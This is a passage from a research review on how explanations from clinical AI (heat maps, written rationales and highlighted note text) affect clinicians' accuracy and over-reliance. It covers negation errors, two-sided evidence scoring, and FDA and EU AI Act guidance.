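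Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of every explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation could score well even if the AI's suggestion was wrong. For example, an X-ray may show a cloudy patch that fits pneumonia, while other signs make pneumonia unlikely.

Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The worst combination was a wrong suggestion with a mostly correct written explanation, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and a highly rated explanation led participants to accept it.

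Poor explanations were also harmful when the AI was right. Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points across cases where a good explanation accompanied wrong advice or a poor explanation accompanied correct advice. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, describes earlier work in which misleading explanations led to worse decisions even though the AI's recommendations were accurate.

Combining the text with a heat map worked best when explanation quality and advice matched, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. This may be because a reader can check whether the heat map highlights the region that the text describes.

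The participants' preferences did not match these results. About 39% ranked the written explanation first, 40% the combination, and 7% the heat map. Participants also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate.

Kayser and colleagues used radiology reports to train their model to write explanations. Such reports mention how certain a finding is and what else it could be, so some participants may have read about a rival diagnosis. The researchers did not vary whether explanations mentioned one, and the radiologists rated what each explanation contained but not what it left out.

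The three possible answers also roughly indicate how certain people were. Among people who thought a finding was present, the share who chose "definitely" over "maybe" did not differ significantly by type of explanation. The explanations changed whether people agreed with the AI, but there is no clear sign that they made those who agreed more certain.

### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians recognise bad AI advice. A randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw explanations and 231 did not.

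Each clinician read nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The descriptions included symptoms and a chest X-ray. The AI rated the likelihood of these diseases, and the explanation was a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that most influenced its rating.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also deliberately trained biased models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not a significant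 improvement, according to Healthcare Dive.

The explanation here was faithful in the sense that matters most for catching errors, because it showed that the model was relying on bones to diagnose a lung infection. Some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A heat map shows which parts of the image the model used, and the clinician has to work out that bone density is a proxy for age and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia.

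Most of the harm from the biased advice occurred without any heat map, so one-sided highlighting can't have caused it. The case descriptions also gave clinicians other information about the patient, yet the biased advice reduced their correct answers by about an eighth with heat maps, and by more without. Showing clinicians contrary evidence elsewhere on the screen is evidently not enough to make them act on it.

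### Differences between individual clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Britain, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the AI's training data, much as a sonographer might compare a fetus with one they saw at 30 weeks.

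The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

Individual clinicians changed by large amounts in both directions, which the averages do not show. With the explanation, one clinician's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians became more accurate and others less. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error), but a hospital could not use those ratings to predict in advance who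 would benefit.

The AI estimated a number of days, so its estimates were not simply right or wrong. Nicolson and colleagues counted over-reliance when a clinician relied on the AI although the clinician's own estimate was closer, and under-reliance when a clinician did not rely on a better AI estimate. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so explanations that made these clinicians follow the AI more would often have helped them. The study had only ten participants and no group that repeated the task without explanations, so it is better evidence of how much individuals can vary than of the average effect of explanations.

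In two other small experiments, most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not significant. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease, and explanations had only a small additional effect on their overall accuracy. Explanations helped in mild cases, where the prediction with an explanation significantly improved accuracy.

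The ophthalmologists also worked faster with explanations. Decisions on chest X-rays took longer, averaging 43.1 seconds with text and a heat map compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation. An explanation can direct attention to the right place or add something else to read, so highlighting a note could speed up or slow down a decision.

Explanations tend to raise clinicians' confidence even when accuracy does not improve. In the ultrasound study, adding explanations to the estimates raised confidence slightly but significantly, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists had more confidence in their diagnoses, and more trust in the AI, when it gave explanations. Xu and colleagues cite the same study as finding no significant difference in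 diagnostic performance.

### Showing clinicians the AI's certainty

A one-sided explanation might matter less if clinicians could see that the model's prediction was uncertain. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested the effect of showing the AI's certainty. In one, showing certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because clinicians stopped checking. In the other, explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

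Fregosi summarises another experiment, under review in 2025, that varied whether the AI's confidence scores were accurate. Well-calibrated scores improved decisions and reduced both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection of advice. High confidence scores on wrong answers led people to follow them. This suggests that printing an accurate "52%" in the readmission note would help, but neither Fregosi nor Jackson and colleagues describe a test of whether it cancels the effect of one-sided highlights.

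### An argument for each diagnosis

*From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) describes a "judicial" medical AI system that presents an explanation for each of two opposing diagnoses and makes no recommendation. The clinician, like a judge, hears both sides before deciding.

Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists looked at 18 difficult X-rays and decided whether a vertebra was fractured. They then saw two heat maps, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture", and could change their answers. Accuracy rose by 0.24 overall, and experienced participants improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced participants benefited less, perhaps because comparing two heat maps took too much mental effort.

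This study is the clearest example of clinicians seeing contrary evidence, and its result is encouraging. But every participant saw both maps on a second look at the same X-rays, and no comparison group took a second look with no maps or only one. It is therefore unclear whether the second map helped or the first was enough. The significant result comes from a subgroup of a 16-person study, and its p-value is just under 0.05.

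Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, designed a larger experiment for medical students and clinicians. It uses ten written cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with symptoms, medical history and laboratory results. In the first five, a simulated AI recommends one diagnosis and argues for it. In the other five, participants see arguments for two diagnoses. Half of the design concerns where the arguments come from:

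- In the Alternative protocol, one system presents both diagnoses.
- In the Antagonist protocol, two systems each argue for a different one.

Fregosi expects the difference to matter because people may think a single system is contradicting itself but see two systems as more like two experts who disagree.

The experiment measures accuracy, confidence and whether clinicians feel that decisions are their own. Clinicians answer a 22-item questionnaire about how much the system steered them, whether the decisions reflect their own judgment and who is responsible for the outcome. Fregosi planned to recruit at least 50 participants. The team was still collecting data in 2025 and does not appear to have published results.

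Even with results, the accuracy comparison will be hard to interpret. Participants always choose between two diagnoses. In the first five cases, the AI recommends the correct one 80% of the time, so someone who just follows it will get four out of five right. In the judicial cases, someone who makes no effort can only guess, and will be right half the time. Fregosi predicts higher accuracy with a single recommendation. The judicial cases also always come last, when participants have had practice and may be tired. They differ from the first five in two ways, since they add a second argument and remove the recommendation. Removing the recommendation was enough by itself to reduce over-reliance in the housing experiment by Le and colleagues.

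The arguments also differ from two-colour highlights. Fregosi explains that they are meant to persuade and are "not necessarily factual". An argument for a weak diagnosis can sound as convincing as one for a strong diagnosis, so the reader learns that there is another side but not how much weight the model gave it. Signed attribution scores are at least meant to convey that weight.

### No comparison of one-sided and two-sided highlights

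The experiments varied whether clinicians saw an explanation, what kind it was, or whether the AI made a recommendation. None held the explanation's format constant and added the evidence against the AI's answer:

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Evidence for a rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No explanation, heat map, similar photographs or text | Not in the text or similar photographs |
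| Kayser and colleagues | No explanation, heat map, text or both | Possibly in some of the text |
| University of Michigan | Accurate and biased models, with and without heat maps | In some case descriptions, but not marked as such |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Clinicians alone, with an estimate, and with an explanation | No separate case for a different age |
| Cabitza and colleagues | The same clinicians before and after two heat maps | In every case |
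| Fregosi and colleagues | One recommendation, or arguments for two diagnoses | In every judicial case |

Another limitation is that only 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used written case descriptions, while 29 used images or video and four used heart tracings. A clinician can see a whole X-ray at a glance, including the parts that a heat map doesn't highlight, but can much more easily miss a follow-up appointment on the last page of a discharge summary. Experiments with images could therefore underestimate the harm from explanations that omit contrary evidence in a long note.

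However, most of these experiments measured how people respond to wrong advice, which is a different problem from exaggerated certainty. In the readmission note, "readmitted" is the more likely outcome, so the advice is reasonable, but the reader may treat a 52% risk as a 75% risk. The Michigan researchers asked clinicians for the likelihood of each disease, but their main result was the share of correct diagnoses, which can be high even when clinicians are far too certain.

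No published experiment seems to have had clinicians read highlighted notes, let alone compared one-sided with two-sided highlights. A direct test would give clinicians the same notes and the same printed probability, and vary only whether the highlights include phrases that count against the predicted class. It would ask them to estimate the risk as well as make a decision, and it would include notes where the model is nearly undecided. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used a similar approach for a different purpose. It gave clinicians an AI's insulin dose with deliberately faulty explanations, made by shuffling the features and their contributions, and did not tell them about the faults.

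Such a test would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 55% on notes where the model is wrong, each group would need about 1,530 readings of such notes. If every clinician read ten of them and saw only one kind of highlight, two groups would require more than 300 clinicians, and more still because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Half of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed had 86 participants or fewer. Asking clinicians for probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions would help, since a shift from 52% towards 75% could be detected with far fewer readings.

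## Highlighted text in clinical notes

The case against one-sided highlights in clinical text relies on two hypothetical patients described by Jethani and colleagues, because there has been no trial of highlighted notes. The first patient has a 52% risk of death, and their clinician reads only the highlights. The second patient's risk of readmission appears to rise from 55% to 80% when the word "denies" is removed from "pt denies chest pain".

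### A 52% risk of death

According to the mortality example, the highlights leave out facts that lower the risk of death and that would have helped the clinician decide how to care for the patient.

The first claim holds only if the notes contain such facts, and a prediction near 50% doesn't guarantee that they do. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients die. In log-odds, the model starts at −2.20 and ends at 0.08, so the evidence for death outweighs the evidence against it by 2.28, and the highlights may omit little contrary evidence. If the model starts at 50% instead, the two sides differ by only 0.08, so unless both are weak, the highlights omit almost as much evidence as they show.

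The second claim is plausible, since a clinician who misses a note that a fever is settling on the current antibiotic might change a treatment that is working. But much of what a clinician needs to know has no bearing on the risk of death. A penicillin allergy, for example, may not affect the prediction at all, so highlighting evidence for and against the prediction in two colours would still leave it unmarked. Adding contrary evidence would make the highlights a fairer explanation of the prediction, but they would still be a poor summary of the patient.

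### Losing a negation

The readmission example is different in kind, because losing "denies" reverses a finding instead of hiding one. Jethani and colleagues use it for an explainer that knows the true outcome, but the same error can occur when software explains the predicted class. To see how, keep their 55% and 80%, and assume that the rest of the note supports 60% and that "denies" means nothing by itself:

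| Words added to the rest of the note | Log-odds of readmission | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 60% |
| "denies" | 0.41 | 60% |
| "chest pain" | 1.39 | 80% |
| "denies chest pain" | 0.20 | 55% |

If "denies" and "chest pain" are separate features, their Shapley values are

φ("chest pain") = ½ [(1.39 − 0.41) + (0.20 − 0.41)] ≈ +0.39

φ("denies") = ½ [(0.41 − 0.41) + (0.20 − 1.39)] ≈ −0.59

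A display that shows only positive scores therefore highlights "chest pain" as a reason to expect readmission but not "denies", although the whole phrase "denies chest pain" lowers the risk from 60% to 55%. Scoring the phrase as one feature would give it a negative score and avoid the error.

The size of the effect is less believable than its direction, because moving from 55% to 80% multiplies the odds by 3.3, which is a lot for one symptom in a long discharge summary.

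A negation that isn't highlighted is easier to miss when it covers a whole list. In "denies fever, cough, leg swelling or chest pain", "denies" comes six words before "chest pain". If the software shows "chest pain" without the rest of the note, the reader can't see the negation. Other qualifiers are just as easy to miss. "Rule out sepsis" means someone still has to test for sepsis, and "no longer has" means the problem is over.

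### Why absent and protective facts matter

Clinicians record absent symptoms because an absence can be strong evidence. Suppose 95% of patients with a disease have a fever, compared with 50% of similar patients without the disease, and a patient's risk starts at 50%. A fever multiplies the odds of disease by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 and raises the risk to 66%, while the absence of fever multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and lowers the risk to 9%. If the model predicts the disease anyway, a highlight that shows only supporting evidence will leave out "no fever", which may be the most informative finding in the note.

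"No fever" in a note also shows that somebody checked, while a note that doesn't mention fever leaves the question open. A reader who sees only highlights can't tell these two situations apart.

Protective facts affect what to do next. In the invented readmission note, "lives with daughter" and "follow-up booked" describe support the patient already has. A discharge team that sees only "prior admission" and "home oxygen" might give a scarce home visit to this patient instead of someone who lives alone.

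### Checking a prediction or skipping the note

Some clinicians have read the note and use the highlights to check the model, while others, like the one in the mortality example, read the highlights instead of the note.

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) draws on consultations with 30 neurosurgeons who had tried an AI that graded brain tumours. Physicians used an explanation's plausibility to decide whether to accept the AI's suggestion, and they assumed that the explanation reflected how the model had decided. Checking plausibility works only if wrong predictions tend to come with implausible explanations. Jin and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on medical images and concluded that the methods failed both this requirement and the requirement to be faithful to the model.

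Highlighting only the evidence for the predicted class should make predictions harder to check in long notes. The record of almost any seriously ill patient contains fifty words that suggest death and another fifty that suggest survival, so software that highlights the fifty that best support its prediction can make that prediction look plausible even when it is wrong. A clinician who has read the note has at least seen the evidence against the prediction too.

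In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with AI tools. When the clinicians could use a language model however they liked, they tended to scan its answer, pick out one confirming cue and move on. They engaged more deeply when they first wrote a note to a specialist and used it as the prompt, or when a visual display let them compare parts of the AI's reasoning. The study was small and did not use highlighted notes, but highlighting only the supporting evidence would make it easy for a reader to stop at the first confirming cue.

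### How software selects text from notes

Some language models calculate attention weights, which determine how much each word or passage contributes to the model's internal summary of the text. These weights are never negative, so a highlight based on them can mark a passage as important but can't show whether the passage counts for or against the predicted class, even if the software displays every weight.

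Other software extracts whole sentences. This keeps "denies" with "chest pain", but a sentence's meaning can still depend on the sentences around it. For example, "Consolidation in the right lung" means something different if the next sentence describes it as old and unchanged.

Language models can also quote passages from a note or summarize it. A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the note, but a person has to read the note to check a summary. Neither check detects whether contrary evidence has been left out. Rahdari and colleagues cite evidence that including references increases clinicians' trust in a language model's answers. They also cite evidence that models do worse on long, messy notes than on tidy summaries, and that the wording of the prompt affects a model's output.

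Asking a model only for evidence that supports a diagnosis may lead it to leave out evidence against it. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (2023), a clinician names a suspected diagnosis, and a language model searches the patient's notes for evidence that might support it and summarises what it finds. In an evaluation with practising radiologists, the models found and summarised relevant evidence better than an older search system. The paper acknowledges that notes may also contain evidence that makes a diagnosis less likely, but the model isn't asked for it.

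### A system that scores evidence both ways

McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, extended this approach. Their system estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs):

1. A language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, reads each earlier report and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has pneumonia, is at risk of it or has trouble swallowing.
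2. After a "yes", it writes a short snippet of evidence. After a "no", it writes nothing.
3. A smaller model gives every snippet a positive or negative score for each of the three conditions.
4. For each condition, the system averages the scores and adds the average to the log-odds of the condition's overall frequency.
5. It ranks the snippets by the average of their squared scores.

As an invented example with one condition, suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia and that three snippets score +2.0, +1.0 and −1.5. The average is 0.5, so the log-odds are −1.39 + 0.5 = −0.89, or a risk of 29%. Squaring removes the signs and puts the contrary snippet second, so a clinician who reads two snippets sees both sides. Ranking by signed score would put it last. (Several weak pieces of contrary evidence would still rank low, as in the readmission note.)

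The interface also shows the risk each snippet would imply by itself. For the first snippet in the example, that risk is 65%, more than twice the overall estimate. McInerney and colleagues noticed that these individual effects looked inflated and asked the clinicians who tested the system to judge mainly the direction of the effects.

Although a snippet can raise or lower the estimate, the language model searches only for supporting evidence, so contrary evidence can be lost before scoring. If a report describes clear lungs, the model should answer that the patient doesn't have pneumonia, and it then writes no snippet for that question. The clear lungs can lower the estimate only if a different question produces a snippet that mentions them.

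The search also lost information. The system's AUROC was 0.733 with the snippets and 0.795 with sentences taken directly from the record. The additive scoring did not cause this gap, since a conventional model given the full text reached 0.796. Predictions were as good with 20 snippets as with all of them but got worse with fewer, and the clinicians in the evaluation looked at only about three per patient. Those few snippets could not account for the whole prediction, whether they supported or opposed it.

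### What clinicians found useful, new or false

Four clinicians who co-wrote the paper tested three versions of the system on 24 cases. They skimmed each patient's record for almost three minutes, estimated the risks and then rated the snippets. They rated 37.8% of the snippets from the full system useful or very useful. The figure was 25.6% when the system ranked sentences from the record instead of written snippets, and 24.2% when it ranked snippets by the language model's confidence instead of their effect on risk. Each percentage comes from just over 50 snippets, and one clinician rated the full system lowest.

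Many of the useful snippets contained information that the clinicians had not seen when they skimmed the record. This is a good argument for such tools, because a clinician with three minutes will miss things with or without highlights, and even a one-sided highlight could be better than a hurried skim. McInerney and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors cause about 795,000 serious harms a year, and they describe records full of copied and irrelevant text.

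The clinicians rated only what the system showed them, so their ratings don't measure what it left out. To audit omissions, clinicians would first read the whole record and list the important facts for and against each diagnosis, then count how many of each the tool had shown. This audit would work equally well for summaries written by newer language models.

For 42 snippets that the language model had put in its own words, a clinician compared the snippet with the report behind it and found five that were wholly or partly false:

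| Snippet | What the report contained |
|---|---|
| The patient has a bleeding colon lesion | The patient used to have one but no longer does |
| The patient has a history of sepsis | An instruction to rule out sepsis |
| The patient has a history of heart failure | Only a coronary bypass operation, in a report that seemed cut off |
| The patient has a mass in her breast | A mass in the heading but not in the body of the report |
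| The patient had a brain tumour removed | A pituitary adenoma, which clinicians don't usually call a brain tumour |

The first two snippets omitted a qualifier, much like "denies" in the hypothetical example from Jethani and colleagues. The clinicians had rated three of the five snippets useful and believed they had already seen four of the five in the record. McInerney and colleagues suggest that some had been true of the patient at another time. A false snippet that fits the patient's history is hard to detect without opening the report.

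Negation also caused errors in the training data. The researchers used the same language model to extract each patient's eventual diagnosis from later reports, and with an early prompt it sometimes recorded pneumonia when the text ruled it out. They noticed this while checking examples and changed the prompt.

In seven cases, clinicians revised their estimates of risk after reading the evidence. Of the eight estimates they revised, seven went up. In two of the seven cases, later records confirmed the condition whose risk they had raised. One clinician raised a patient's risk of cancer from "unlikely" to "somewhat likely" because the patient was waiting for a biopsy, although there was no result yet. One would expect a search for supporting evidence to raise more estimates than it lowers, but five of the eight had started at "unlikely", the lowest option, and could only rise. McInerney and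 colleagues conclude that such a system might help clinicians catch more diagnoses but also raise more false alarms, which they consider a reasonable trade-off.

### What US guidance asks for

Neither US guidance nor the EU AI Act explicitly requires an explanation to include contrary evidence.

The US rules depend on whether software counts as a medical device. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, last revised in January 2026, describes four criteria that decision-support software must meet to fall outside that category. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

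The FDA recommends that developers identify the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show relevant facts about the patient. The output should also cover "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. The inputs should not omit material information, but a model can process an entire note and still highlight only one side of it. The FDA also advises developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and make further detail available, which allows a short highlight.

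The FDA comes closest to asking for contrary evidence in its examples about drugs. Software that ranks cancer drugs can meet the fourth criterion if, among other things, it shows the warnings and contraindications from each drug's label. Software that ranks depression treatments fails the criterion partly because it omits them. A contraindication is a reason not to give a drug, but the guidance has no equivalent for risk predictions. In another example, mammography software fails partly because it doesn't reveal the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". Findings that lower a risk could count as key variables, although the FDA doesn't specify this.

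The FDA may or may not enforce its device rules on the two hypothetical tools. It does not intend to enforce them on software that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate treatment, remains a device, as does software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate. None of the examples is a model that predicts readmission from a discharge summary.

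The FDA guidance excludes critical, time-sensitive decisions from the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The clinician in the mortality example is also unlikely to have time at the start of an ordinary shift. The FDA also warns that people who over-rely on software may fail to act because nothing prompted them to. Clinicians who over-rely on highlighting may miss a fact in the note for this reason if it isn't highlighted.

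### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act puts its main demands on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Article 13, as amended to July 2026 and published on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". One could argue that nobody can interpret a highlight properly without knowing that it shows only evidence for the predicted class, but the article doesn't specify this. It requires "complete" information in the instructions for use, but not in the explanation of each prediction.

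Patients have a weaker claim than hospitals. The right to an explanation, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers the AI's role in a decision and the decision's "main elements". These might include strong contrary evidence, but the text doesn't specify. The right also applies only to systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, whereas AI in medical devices comes under Annex I. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) reads the Act more broadly, as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, but notes that it doesn't specify what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

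Article 13 does not yet apply because an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk obligations. The institute's *Article 13* page gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the Annex I group.

The article may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to adopt specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The European Parliament's public health committee largely kept the Commission's wider proposal on medical devices, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according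 to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### Designing highlights for notes

The recommendation with the strongest support is to keep negations with the findings they modify. Highlighting a finding without its negation creates a false statement. This error has occurred in a real system, and preventing it requires highlighting only a few more words. Software can score "denies chest pain" as one phrase and repeat the negation for every item it extracts from a list. It should treat "rule out" and "no longer has" the same way. Five false snippets are too few to show how often such errors occur, but the same fix applies whatever the rate.

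The clinicians who accepted the false snippets could have caught them by opening the reports, so each highlight or snippet should link to its exact place in the dated note. Rahdari and colleagues found that clinicians disliked layered and nested interfaces, so the passage should open beside the snippet rather than behind several menus. These links help people who want to check something, but they do little for a clinician who has no time to read.

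Printing the probability beside the highlights has moderate support. It gives readers the number itself, which one-sided highlights can lead them to misjudge, but in the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, lay readers who could see the AI's confidence still followed some bad advice. The clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues disliked probabilistic language, though a number might still help them. The probability also has to fit the hospital's own patients. This is easy with the system that McInerney and colleagues built, because the base rate is a separate term. A hospital can replace it without retraining the model if the evidence carries the same weight there. Showing the base rate as well, as in "52%, compared with 10% for the average patient here", would show the reader how far the evidence had moved the estimate.

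The case for highlighting evidence both for and against a diagnosis is strong in theory but has little experimental support. Proofs and worked examples show what a one-sided display can hide, but two-sided highlights did not significantly improve lay readers' accuracy, and no controlled comparison has tested them with clinicians. An AUROC of 0.795 against 0.796 suggests that signed scores need not reduce accuracy. A system that searches notes with a language model should also prompt it for evidence that makes the diagnosis less likely, since two-sided scoring can't recover evidence the search missed. Nobody has tested this extra prompt in McInerney and colleagues' system, and it could also produce false snippets.

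Only indirect evidence suggests that a label explaining the highlights would help. Physicians tend to assume that an explanation accurately describes the model's decision, and in Enke's experiment with numbers, a reminder about hidden evidence roughly halved people's neglect of it. If a display highlights only the words that raised the estimate, the label could read, "Marked words raised the estimated risk of readmission. Unmarked text may lower it."
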